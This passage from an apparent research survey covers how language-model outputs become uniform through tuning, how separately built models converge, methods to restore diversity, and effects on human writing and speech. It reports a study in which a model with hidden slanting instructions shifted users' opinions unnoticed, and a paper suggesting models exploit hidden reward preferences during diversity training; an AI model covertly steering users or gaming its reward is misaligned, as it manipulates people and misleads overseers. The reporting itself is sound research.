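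Which measure matters depends on how people use the answers. A programmer who generates 32 candidate programs and discards the broken ones benefits from having more distinct working programs. If ten students each ask for one story, the variety of their stories depends on how much the good answers resemble each other. A model that produces more distinct good answers overall could still give the students more similar stories.

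### Whether one answer can contain many views

Answers can also become more alike because each one covers more. Suppose a base model is asked many times whether schools should ban homework, and each answer gives one argument, sometimes for a ban and sometimes against. If a tuned model gives both sides every time, its answers will be almost identical, but each reader will see more of the debate. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) investigated whether tuned answers combine views in this way.

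Distances between answers can't show whether a model has kept the views that matter. As Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge, similar answers could preserve those views, and varied answers could lose some of them. On a set of conversations about contested topics, Think's answers lost 78% of the base model's diversity. Yet they still contradicted each other more than they agreed, according to a classifier that checks pairs of texts for contradiction. Instruct's answers agreed more than they contradicted each other, which suggests that its positions had narrowed along with its phrasing. The researchers couldn't tell whether Think's contradictions reflected a range of views or an incoherent model.

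## Similar answers from different models, and ways to widen them

A user who keeps getting the same answer from one chatbot may also get it from another company's. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) sent 105 language models 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", usually eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to the tree request, so two of those answers drawn at random would match at least 90% of the time (0.95²). "Hammer" made up 95% of the tools and "rose" 92% of the flowers. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

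In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. When models gave a different answer, it was mostly the same second choice. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup. The one-word limit doesn't explain the agreement on trees, since "oak" was just as common without it.

Parikh scored each model, in bits, by how surprising its answers were given the other models' answers. Each extra bit means the answers were half as likely. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional, but the latest generation of Claude models reversed that trend. The small open model Phi-4 had the highest score, 5.30, partly because it made mistakes such as naming "barometer" as a kind of weather.

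### Longer answers to open-ended prompts

*Artificial Hivemind* tested models on real user requests. Jiang and colleagues started with 37,426 prompts to GPT-4 and kept 26,070 that allow many reasonable answers, more than half of them requests for creative content. They sent 100 of these to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered each prompt 50 times at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9.

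The average embedding similarity between one model's answers to a prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in an advertisement for phone cases. The 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight different models on average.

These similarity scores overstate how much the models agree. When Schaeffer and colleagues looked only at pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same prompt, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. The figure of eight models is also ambiguous. All 50 answers would come from one model if each model's answers formed a separate group, and from about 22 models if the answers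 were completely mixed, so eight falls between these extremes.

Neither study compared the models with people. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so a group of human writers might also do it often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. Parikh compared models' one-word answers with those from studies that asked people to name members of a category. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories.

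Models differ more in style than in ideas. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted em dashes in text from models that had been told to avoid them. GPT-4.1 still used 9.10 per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 used 5.41, while Gemini 2.5 Pro used none. Models also differ in the details they repeat in fiction. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite put a lighthouse in half of the 20,000 stories generated for *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), and Google's Gemma models favor the name Elara, according to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. Switching models may therefore give a reader the same idea in a noticeably different style.

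### Model answers compared with a web search

On factual topics, the diversity of models' answers can be compared with that of web search results. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured epistemic diversity, which they define as the variety of claims about the world in a set of answers. They put 155 topics, including historical events and public figures from 12 countries, into 200 prompt templates such as "write me an essay about [topic]". They collected 1.7 million answers from 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025.

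A language model split the answers into 70 million claims, and a classifier grouped claims that entail each other. The diversity score is the effective number of different claims.

Comparing equal numbers of claims would understate the diversity of the more varied model, because its sample would be missing more of its rare claims. Wright and colleagues estimated each sample's coverage, the share of the claims a model tends to produce that already appear in the sample. This is roughly 1 minus the share of claims that occurred only once. They then reduced the larger samples until the coverage was equal.

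Diversity rose over time in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5 was the most diverse model, with an average effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, but the first 40 Google results had 3,110, or 18.7% more. The real gap is probably larger, because the search results often had lower coverage than the models' answers. Small models produced more varied claims than large ones. Giving a model passages from web pages added about 657 to an average effective number of 940 claims.

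The added passages helped most when the search results were varied, as they were for topics about the United States. For five of the eight countries tested, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language Wikipedia.

The study didn't check whether the claims were true, so an invented claim counted as much as a real one. This could explain some of the small models' advantage if more of their claims are invented. The comparison with search applies to people as a group, since few individuals would read 40 pages about a topic.

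*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) found a similar problem in leading models, which often repeat a few standard answers when many others are valid.

### Why separately built models agree

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists several likely causes: companies train their models on overlapping collections of web pages, use similar designs and tune them in similar ways. Jiang and colleagues add that some models may have learned from text that other models wrote. Researchers have tested parts of these explanations, mostly by studying how one model changes during training.

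Parikh's results are evidence against the simplest explanation, that models repeat whatever is most common on the web. The models' favorite answer was the most frequent word among the candidates in only 14 of 96 categories, and "serendipity" ranked 113th of 122 by frequency. If models had picked words in proportion to their frequency, the favorite would have had an average share of 12% instead of 63%. Web text could still influence the answers in other ways. For instance, "serendipity" may be rare in general but common in lists of people's favorite words.

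Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested whether a model's favorite answers come from the base model or from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the topics they planned to test. The model learned the format "X is a Y", and it clearly preferred one comparison for four of five new topics. Since the fine-tuning data contained none of these comparisons, the preferences probably came from the base model.

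The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic to the training data. When the added metaphor used the model's most common comparison, that comparison's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common comparison, the share reached only 1% to 12%. A single example of "Time is a sandwich" had no effect, and the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. It took five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor to change this.

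This is good evidence that fine-tuning can bring out a preference it didn't teach. It doesn't show that shared web data makes different models give similar answers, because the experiment used only one base model. That model's training text may also have included chatbot answers, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of human-written web text.

In Parikh's study of three families of open models with published intermediate versions, supervised fine-tuning moved the answers toward those of other models more than any other stage did. The examples used in that stage often come from other companies' models. For example, the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 Instruct, which Karouzos and colleagues studied, included answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. If several companies use the same source, their models could learn to give similar answers. However, neither study varied the source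 and measured whether models from different companies became less alike.

Reward models could have the same effect if companies train them on similar ratings. Suppose three models compare time to a river 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, and a reward model scores that comparison 0.2 higher than the alternative. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, the optimally tuned models would use it 83%, 88% and 92% of the time. Tuning would narrow the range from 20 percentage points to 9, even if people liked both comparisons equally.

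Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 comparisons for each of 500 pairs. They compared these judgments with scores from six reward models and from language models used as judges. The scores matched the average human judgment less well when the answers were of similar quality or when raters disagreed. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models often favor one of several answers that people find equally good.

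The drop in correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because when people rate a set of answers almost equally, most of the remaining differences in their ratings are noise, and even an accurate reward model would correlate less with them. A more direct test would measure how much a reward model's scores differ among equally good answers. It would also have to check whether different companies' reward models favor the same ones.

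### Asking for several answers at once

A model's most likely reply to a request for one joke is the same joke every time, but even its most likely reply to a request for five jokes usually contains five different ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, which asks the model for several answers and a probability for each. A user can then read all the answers, or a program can pick one at random, either with equal chances or according to the stated probabilities.

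The theory is that asking a model for probabilities leads it to describe the range of answers it learned from its original training text. When asked to name a US state, models kept giving answers such as California and Texas. But when Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities, its average probabilities over ten trials were close to how often the states appear in a large collection of web text.

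Instruction-tuned models can describe a distribution more easily than they can sample from it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model that was supposed to vary its answers according to given probabilities chose the same answer in over 94% of calls. Using a program to do the sampling avoids this problem.

On poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse by embedding distance as asking for one at a time. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

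| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, almost the whole gain came from asking for a list. The probabilities made more of a difference for poems and stories.

Verbalized Sampling also recovered some of the diversity that preference tuning had removed. A 70-billion-parameter base model scored 45.4% for diversity on poems. After tuning, it scored 10.8% with ordinary requests and about 30% with Verbalized Sampling. Users can increase diversity further by asking only for answers whose stated probability is below a limit, such as 10%.

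Varied data was also useful for training other models. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics questions with each method, then fine-tuned three small models on the questions. The small models' average accuracy was 32.8% before this training. It fell to 30.6% after training on questions requested one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with Verbalized Sampling.

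The basic version somewhat lowered the quality of creative writing, especially in smaller models, and asking for too many answers at once made the answers worse. Having the model reason first, or asking for more answers over several turns, improved quality in the larger models. The model also generates five answers even when the user needs only one.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking a model to state probabilities helped little or not at all on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the correct ones when simply asked for all of them and 87.2% when it also had to state probabilities. With the original Verbalized Sampling prompt, it covered 77.6%, compared with 76.3% for a similar prompt without probabilities. The paper instead proposes a router that chooses which model answers each prompt.

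Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured variety within each model, so it isn't clear how much Verbalized Sampling would help someone who combines answers from several models. If models share their second choices as well as their first, as they did with mustard, their lists of answers could overlap heavily.

### Personas and reworded prompts

Another option is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of the prompt "Write a metaphor about [topic]" with 15 models and 12 topics. In one, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and in another, they told it to think of the metaphor most language models would produce and then choose something else.

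The poet prompt had the largest effect on embeddings. It nearly tripled their effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions the answers vary in, from 43.7 to 120.2. But when a language model sorted the answers by their main idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which wasn't statistically significant. The most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the model could classify, but the share it couldn't classify roughly doubled. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure whether the new metaphors were good.

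Personas that represent social groups can fail to reflect disagreement within those groups. In an experiment in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, a model answered 20 opinion questions with five personas per question, giving 50 answers for each combination of question and persona. In 57 of the 100 combinations, all 50 answers were the same. Such consistency would be reasonable for a single person with settled views, but members of a group often disagree.

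*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared persona prompts with OpinionGPT, which has separately fine-tuned modules for different groups. Depending on the group, 6 to 17 questions got only one answer with persona prompts, compared with 0 to 7 with OpinionGPT. Without a persona, 10 questions got only one answer, so persona prompts made the answers more uniform for some groups.

Prompting a model to reason in different languages can also widen the range of its answers, according to *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026).

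### Training for variety

Prompting has to be done by the user or whoever builds the product, but model developers can instead change the training. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) add a deviation term to preference-training methods such as DPO. Deviation is how much an answer differs from others to the same prompt.

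At the machine-learning conference ICLR, Slocum presented a method called SPL, which changes the KL penalty. That penalty has two parts. One rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers, and the other keeps it close to the reference model. Normally both have the same weight, β, but SPL gives the first its own weight, α:

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) + α H(p) + β Σ p(y) ln p_ref(y)

H(p) is the entropy of the distribution over whole answers. The best model is then proportional to

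p_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

This is the ordinary optimum with the probability of every whole answer raised to the power β/α, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. If α is twice β, the power is one half. In the earlier example of the "What" and "Why" jokes, tuning raised the probability of the "What" joke from 40% to 82%. Raising the probability of each whole joke to the power of one half and rescaling would bring it back to exactly 40%.

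The same power makes bad answers more likely. A good answer that was 10,000 times as likely as a bad one becomes only 100 times as likely. In Slocum's experiments, SPL text stayed coherent at settings where DPO with a higher temperature did not. On difficult mathematics problems, 30% to 40% of the solutions from DPO models were duplicates, while SPL models gave more varied ones.

Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, change the training examples instead. They draw answers from both the base model and the tuned model, and have the tuned model rewrite the base model's answers, aiming to keep the ideas but not the clumsy form. After discarding answers that are unsafe or don't follow the instructions, they build preference pairs that favor answers that add something new.

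*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) first trains a model further on varied creative writing. It applies only part of the resulting weight changes so that the model still follows instructions, then uses reinforcement learning to reward variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with special tokens that each trigger a different mode of answering. Springer and colleagues start earlier, by pretraining on documents labeled with descriptions of their content, and then try to keep those labels varied during later training.

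### What diversity scores miss

A training method that rewards variety can only preserve the kinds of variety it measures. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, points out that researchers had mostly judged such methods by differences in wording and embeddings. These measures can miss similarities in story openings and emotional arcs that remain after training.

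Suppose a model writes ten stories about ten different people, from a baker to an astronaut. Each story opens with the weather, takes the character through a loss and ends with quiet hope. The stories would use different words, and their embeddings would probably be far apart because the subjects have little in common. The effective number of stories is 10 when counted by subject but 1 when counted by emotional arc.

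The paper's preliminary explanation is that the model learns to exploit hidden preferences in the reward, and training then amplifies them. For example, if a reward model slightly prefers hopeful endings, a model that also has to be diverse can score well on both by changing the characters and keeping the ending. The diversity term could hide the problem, because the score would rise while the plots stayed the same.

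Similar gaps between measures appeared without diversity training, both with the poet prompt and in the tuned Olmo 3 models. A gain on one diversity measure is therefore weak evidence of a gain on another.

Adding emotional arcs to the training objective would make the arcs more varied, but the model's stories could still be alike in some other way, such as always giving the main character the same moral dilemma. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) argues that lexical and embedding measures don't specify which properties of a story are worth preserving. Which properties matter depends on how the text will be used. A game studio that wants players to reach different endings should count the distinct endings, and a teacher who wants ten different essay openings should compare the openings.

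## Effects on people who write with and read AI prose

A language model can help each writer in a group produce a better text and still make the collection worse for readers, because the texts become more alike. Suppose eight people each write a story for a magazine. Working alone, they use eight different plots, and readers rate each story 6 out of 10. With a model's help, readers rate each story 7, but five of the writers accept the same suggested plot, so the magazine has only four plots. Someone who reads one story gains a point, but someone who reads all eight, and gets nothing from a plot they have already seen, goes from 48 points to 28.

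If one of those five writers rejected the suggestion, this reader's total would rise to 34, but that writer's story would drop from 7 to 6. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves the group worse off.

### Short stories with suggested plots

Doshi and Hauser had 293 people write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had used AI. Access to five ideas raised ratings of novelty by 8.1% and usefulness by 9.0%, while access to one idea raised novelty by 5.4% and usefulness by 3.7%. The usefulness rating included the story's potential as a book. Writers who had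 scored low on a creativity test gained the most, and those who had scored high gained almost nothing.

The researchers also measured how close each story's embedding was to the average of the other stories in its group, on a scale up to 100. Similarity rose only slightly, by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five, or about a tenth of the full range among the unaided stories. This is consistent with the higher novelty ratings, because each rater read only six stories and couldn't tell which plots were common in the whole set.

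Other studies report larger losses. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined the available experiments and estimated that AI help reduces the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations. The estimate comes from only six comparisons with 1,017 participants, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 1.33. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a reanalysis in which only 6% of the toy ideas people developed with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of those they developed alone.

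The contrast is also large when the model writes the whole text. In *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), Moon and colleagues found that each additional human essay added about two to eight times as much variety of meaning to a collection as an essay by GPT-4. This compares human authors with an AI author, so it is weak evidence about people who accept a few suggestions.

### A base model and a tuned one

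Doshi and Hauser gave people only a tuned model, so their experiment can't show whether tuning made the stories more alike. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) compared a tuned model with an untuned one. They hired 38 native English speakers with experience in writing or copyediting, who wrote 300 essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a model tuned on human feedback. When working with a model, writers could press the tab key to see five possible continuations. With either model, they accepted a suggestion about 70% of the times they requested one, and about a third of the text came from the model.

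Another model then reduced every essay to its key points. Padmakumar and He scored the similarity of essays on the same topic with Rouge-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The average score was 0.154 for unaided essays, 0.158 for those written with GPT-3 and 0.166 for those written with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT essays were significantly more alike than the unaided ones. By one count, 94% of the key points in the unaided essays were distinct, compared with 93% with GPT-3 and 88% with InstructGPT.

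Much of this comes from the suggestions themselves. InstructGPT's five continuations were more similar to one another than GPT-3's (0.20 against 0.11). The text people typed themselves was about as varied with either model as without one.

GPT-3 and InstructGPT both ran at a temperature of 0.9, so a difference in temperature can't be the cause. AI help in general can't be the cause either, since GPT-3 wrote as much of the text as InstructGPT did. Tuning is the most likely reason the models behaved differently, but the experiment doesn't show which stage of tuning was responsible. InstructGPT's tuning included both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and supervised fine-tuning removed most of the variety in one line of Olmo 3 models.

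### Who supplies the idea

AI help doesn't have to come at the start of the work. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors and explain them. Some had no AI help. Some came up with their own metaphor and got AI suggestions only for the explanation, and others got suggestions for both. The table shows how close the metaphors on each topic were to their group's average, so a higher number means less variety:

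| AI help | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Explanation only | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| Metaphor and explanation | 0.457 | 0.451 |

Metaphors became clearly more alike only when the AI supplied them. Without AI, non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than native speakers', but this difference was no longer detectable when both groups used AI metaphors. When Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the comparison, people who had used AI only to explain their metaphors also became more alike in their wording, although their ideas stayed varied.

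A separate panel of 351 people rated writers who had received AI ideas as more creative. Writers who want good ratings therefore have a reason to choose the kind of help that most reduces the group's variety.

Dong and Yakura also tried replacing the human writers with models that played people of the same backgrounds. Every simulated group's writing was less varied than every human group's. Raising the temperature lowered similarity to about 0.50, which is still higher than any figure in the table. Only GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 2.0 went lower, and 14.3% of its words were gibberish. This tests a sampling setting directly, but only on models writing alone. Nobody has shown how a higher temperature would affect people who choose among a model's suggestions.

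Restricting AI to editing doesn't always protect the ideas either. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each came with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision. The researchers had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise the same drafts. The students' revisions changed the meaning slightly and in many directions, while the models' revisions changed it more and mostly in the same direction.

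This happened even when the instruction was to fix only the grammar. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit dropped "perhaps" and reversed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

In a second experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a model however they liked. Essays by people who had the model write much of the text were nearly 70% more likely to take no side. But these people chose to rely on the model, and people without a firm opinion may have been the most willing to do so. The heavy users also said their essays were less creative and didn't sound like them.

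### Indian and American writers

A model's default suggestions suit some writers better than others. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about their favorite food, public figure and festival, and to draft an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half wrote without AI suggestions, and the rest saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

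The suggestions cut writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans. They made up 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans', although Indians had to modify them more often. The first food suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. None of the 24 Indians who wrote without suggestions chose sushi, but it appeared in three essays by the 36 who had them. Most people ignored the Christmas suggestion, and the share of Indians who wrote about Christmas was 12.5% without suggestions and 13.9% with them.

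The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when people had suggestions. A simple classifier identified the writer's country 90.6% of the time when people wrote alone and 83.5% when they had suggestions. For the emails, which have no reason to mention food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, so the change went beyond the choice of topic. One Indian participant who wrote alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while another who had suggestions wrote of lights, sweets and "joyous celebrations".

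Meanwhile, the vocabulary within each Indian text became more varied and reached the American level. A teacher reading one essay at a time would have seen richer language but not the convergence between essays.

Indian writing moved toward unaided American writing more than the reverse, but both shifts were small. The similarity results are also less certain than they look, because the test treated the 2,784 pairs of unaided texts as separate observations even though they came from only 53 people. The experiment varied only whether people had the model's suggestions, so the Western defaults could come from the web text it was trained on, its tuning or both.

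### Opinions

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether a model's suggestions can also change what people think. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, while the others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side.

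People who used a slanted model were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the model's side. In a survey afterward, 45% of those who had used the favorable model said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effects on the survey answers were small, at 0.22 standard deviations for the favorable model and 0.19 for the critical one. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those who disagreed with the model, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

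Haste explains part of the effect on the posts, since people who finished quickly followed the model more. But those who spent four to six minutes on the task also followed it, and on average people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

A prompt caused this effect, not sampling or tuning. The experiment matters for uniformity because it shows a model can influence people beyond the words they accept from it. If tuning led a popular chatbot to give most users the same argument, their opinions might converge too, but Jakesch and colleagues didn't test that.

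### When writers stay varied

Some experiments have found no loss of variety. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), access to AI raised the quality of students' essays by 0.34 standard deviations without making them detectably more alike. In a later session without AI, the same students still scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, though this could be chance (p = 0.083). They may have used AI partly to learn about the topic, and so done more of the writing themselves.

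*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment, but with 300 plots that a model had written in ten personas. Writers who saw these plots didn't produce significantly more similar stories. With only 97 stories, though, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the original one.

*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) compared essays by people who had no AI assistant, one, or two. Having one assistant made the ideas in people's essays more alike, while having two left them as varied as those of people without AI. About 41% of the recruits didn't produce two usable essays, probably in part because many were automated accounts. Still, the results suggest that the uniformity comes from giving everyone the same narrow set of suggestions, which a product could avoid.

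Laboratory tasks may exaggerate the problem. Paid participants have little at stake in a short essay on an assigned topic, and Padmakumar and He required participants to request suggestions at least five times per essay. At work, people bring their own notes, facts and purposes, which should lead a model to different suggestions. But a single session can't measure the effect of using the same chatbot for years. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that existing studies cover only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users.

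Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. According to *AI and jobs*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 online chess players and found that feedback from AI analysis tools improved their play but led them to choose similar openings. Chess moves don't involve prose or preference-tuned text, so people can converge simply because they all follow the same good advice. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a similar pattern in research, where scientists who use AI publish more and are cited more, while the range of topics narrows. That comparison is observational and includes older kinds of AI that don't generate text.

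### AI vocabulary in scientific papers

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, searched 15.1 million biomedical abstracts for words that had suddenly become common. They extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict how many abstracts would contain it in 2024. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted. The share of abstracts containing "potential", a much more common word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted.

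Earlier jumps in vocabulary followed events. During the COVID-19 pandemic, almost all the new words were content words, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In 2024, almost all were style words, and two thirds of those were verbs.

The researchers estimated how many abstracts had gone through a language model by counting those with at least one of ten common marker words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably". The share was 13.4 percentage points higher than predicted. A separate set of 291 rarer words gave a difference of 13.6 points. They concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts. The true share could be higher, because text edited by AI may contain none of these words.

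The estimate is a minimum only if people didn't start using the words on their own. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate AI-edited text from text by people who have picked up AI vocabulary, though they expect the effect of people picking it up to be much smaller and slower. The estimate was about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Researchers there may use AI more, or native English speakers may be better at noticing the words it overuses and deleting them.

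The spread of new favorite words is only indirect evidence that papers have become more alike. A study of 880,000 texts provides more direct evidence. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), it found that style had become more uniform while core content stayed the same. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that traces of authors' native languages in research abstracts had weakened since language models came into use, and that they weakened further when one model rewrote every abstract. The rewriting result is an upper bound on the effect in practice, because authors use different models and often edit only part of a text.

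### AI vocabulary in speech

A scientist can paste "delve" into an abstract without adopting the word, but this is much harder to do in conversation. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) therefore transcribed 737,083 hours of podcasts and used a classifier to keep only unscripted conversation. For each word that ChatGPT favors, they predicted how often people would have used it without ChatGPT, based on a combination of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release.

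In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than predicted 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The increase was 31% in business podcasts and 9% in a sample from all categories, and sports podcasts showed a slight decrease. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common and 8 less common.

An experiment with 496 people showed how this could happen. They played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 had noticed anything about its vocabulary. The experiment assigned the words at random, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. But the effect was about as large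 as in studies of conversations between people, and the experiment didn't measure how long it lasts.

The result is compatible with Padmakumar and He's finding that people's own passages stayed as varied as before, because the two studies measured different things. Someone can pick up a word from a chatbot without their arguments becoming less original.

Adopting a rare word can make speech more varied for a while. Suppose people say "explore" 95% of the time and "delve" 5%. If the use of "delve" rose by 44%, to 7.2%, the effective number of options would rise from 1.22 to 1.30. The podcast data are therefore evidence that ChatGPT influences how people talk, but not that people now talk more alike.

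### A style that readers recognize

The use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below the predicted level, by 15% in science and technology and by 35% in the sample from all categories. People now see the word less often because newer GPT models use it much less, which could explain a return to the predicted level but not a drop below it. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI.

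Complaints in 2026 are more often about sentence patterns than single words. Users have nicknamed the style of Anthropic's models "Claudish" and point to formulas such as "It's not X, it's Y" and "Honest caveat", and to clipped, jargon-filled phrases that seem to become more common after a model has worked alone for a long time. Some also complain that when Claude revises a report, it describes the changes to readers who never saw the earlier draft. These are users' impressions rather than measurements, but counts of em dashes and recurring names in fiction show that particular models have strong habits.

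Such habits also help detectors that don't rely on watermarks. A reader's comment under Aaronson's post quotes an article about one of them, Pangram. According to the article, Pangram detects the preferences that training instills in a model, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 were the hardest models to detect because they had learned only to imitate the range of human writing. If so, the tuning that made InstructGPT's suggestions repetitive also makes AI text easier to identify. The account is second-hand and includes no test.

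Readers may like a text less once they recognize that it came from AI. The favorable ratings in the experiments by Doshi and Hauser and by Dong and Yakura came from people who read only a few short pieces and didn't know which writers had used AI. Someone who sees the same phrases every day may respond differently. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Jack Despain Zhou describes recognizing Claude's prose in YouTube videos, conference talks, and articles that people submit for publication under their own names. Zhou calls the result "a great de-individualization". This is one reader's account, and Zhou could be wrong about which texts came from Claude.

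### Spellcheckers, style guides and second languages

Schools, style guides and spellcheckers have also made writing more uniform, often to readers' benefit, as when dictionaries standardized spelling. Software that pushes people toward predictable words isn't new. Padmakumar and He cite a 2020 experiment in which predictive keyboards led people to write shorter image captions with fewer rare words.

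Unlike a spellchecker's corrections, AI suggestions also affect content. They can propose Christmas as a favorite festival or remove "perhaps" from a conclusion. Agarwal and colleagues checked whether corrected grammar could explain why Indian and American texts converged. Errors fell by similar amounts in both groups, and the drop among Indians wasn't statistically significant, which suggests that grammar wasn't the main cause. AI suggestions also differ from style guides, which vary by publisher and have rules that an author can read and dispute. A chatbot's preferences are mostly unwritten, and a few companies' models reach more than a billion people.

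The strongest argument for AI help is that it can let people who write in a second language, such as researchers, be judged on their work rather than their English. Losing a few traces of their native language may matter little in comparison. But Yakura and colleagues warn that AI vocabulary such as "delve" may come to suggest low skill or careless use of AI, and non-native speakers may find it harder to notice and remove these words.

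AI help may narrow non-native speakers' ideas less when they use it in their own language. Dong and Yakura gave non-native English speakers this option and translated the results into English. About 37% of those who had AI help chose their own language, and their metaphors were slightly more varied than those of people who used the AI in English. This comparison was exploratory, and people chose the language themselves, so the difference may come from the people rather than the language.

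The experiments also leave out a possible gain in variety, because they compare texts by people who would have written in English anyway. If AI help allows ten more researchers to publish in English, readers get ten sets of results they couldn't have read before, even if all ten researchers use the same stock phrases.

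## Effects on the text that later models learn from

AI companies collect much of their training text from the web, so text written by one model can become part of the next model's training data. If each model's output is slightly less varied than its training text, the loss of variety can compound over generations.

### How a small loss compounds

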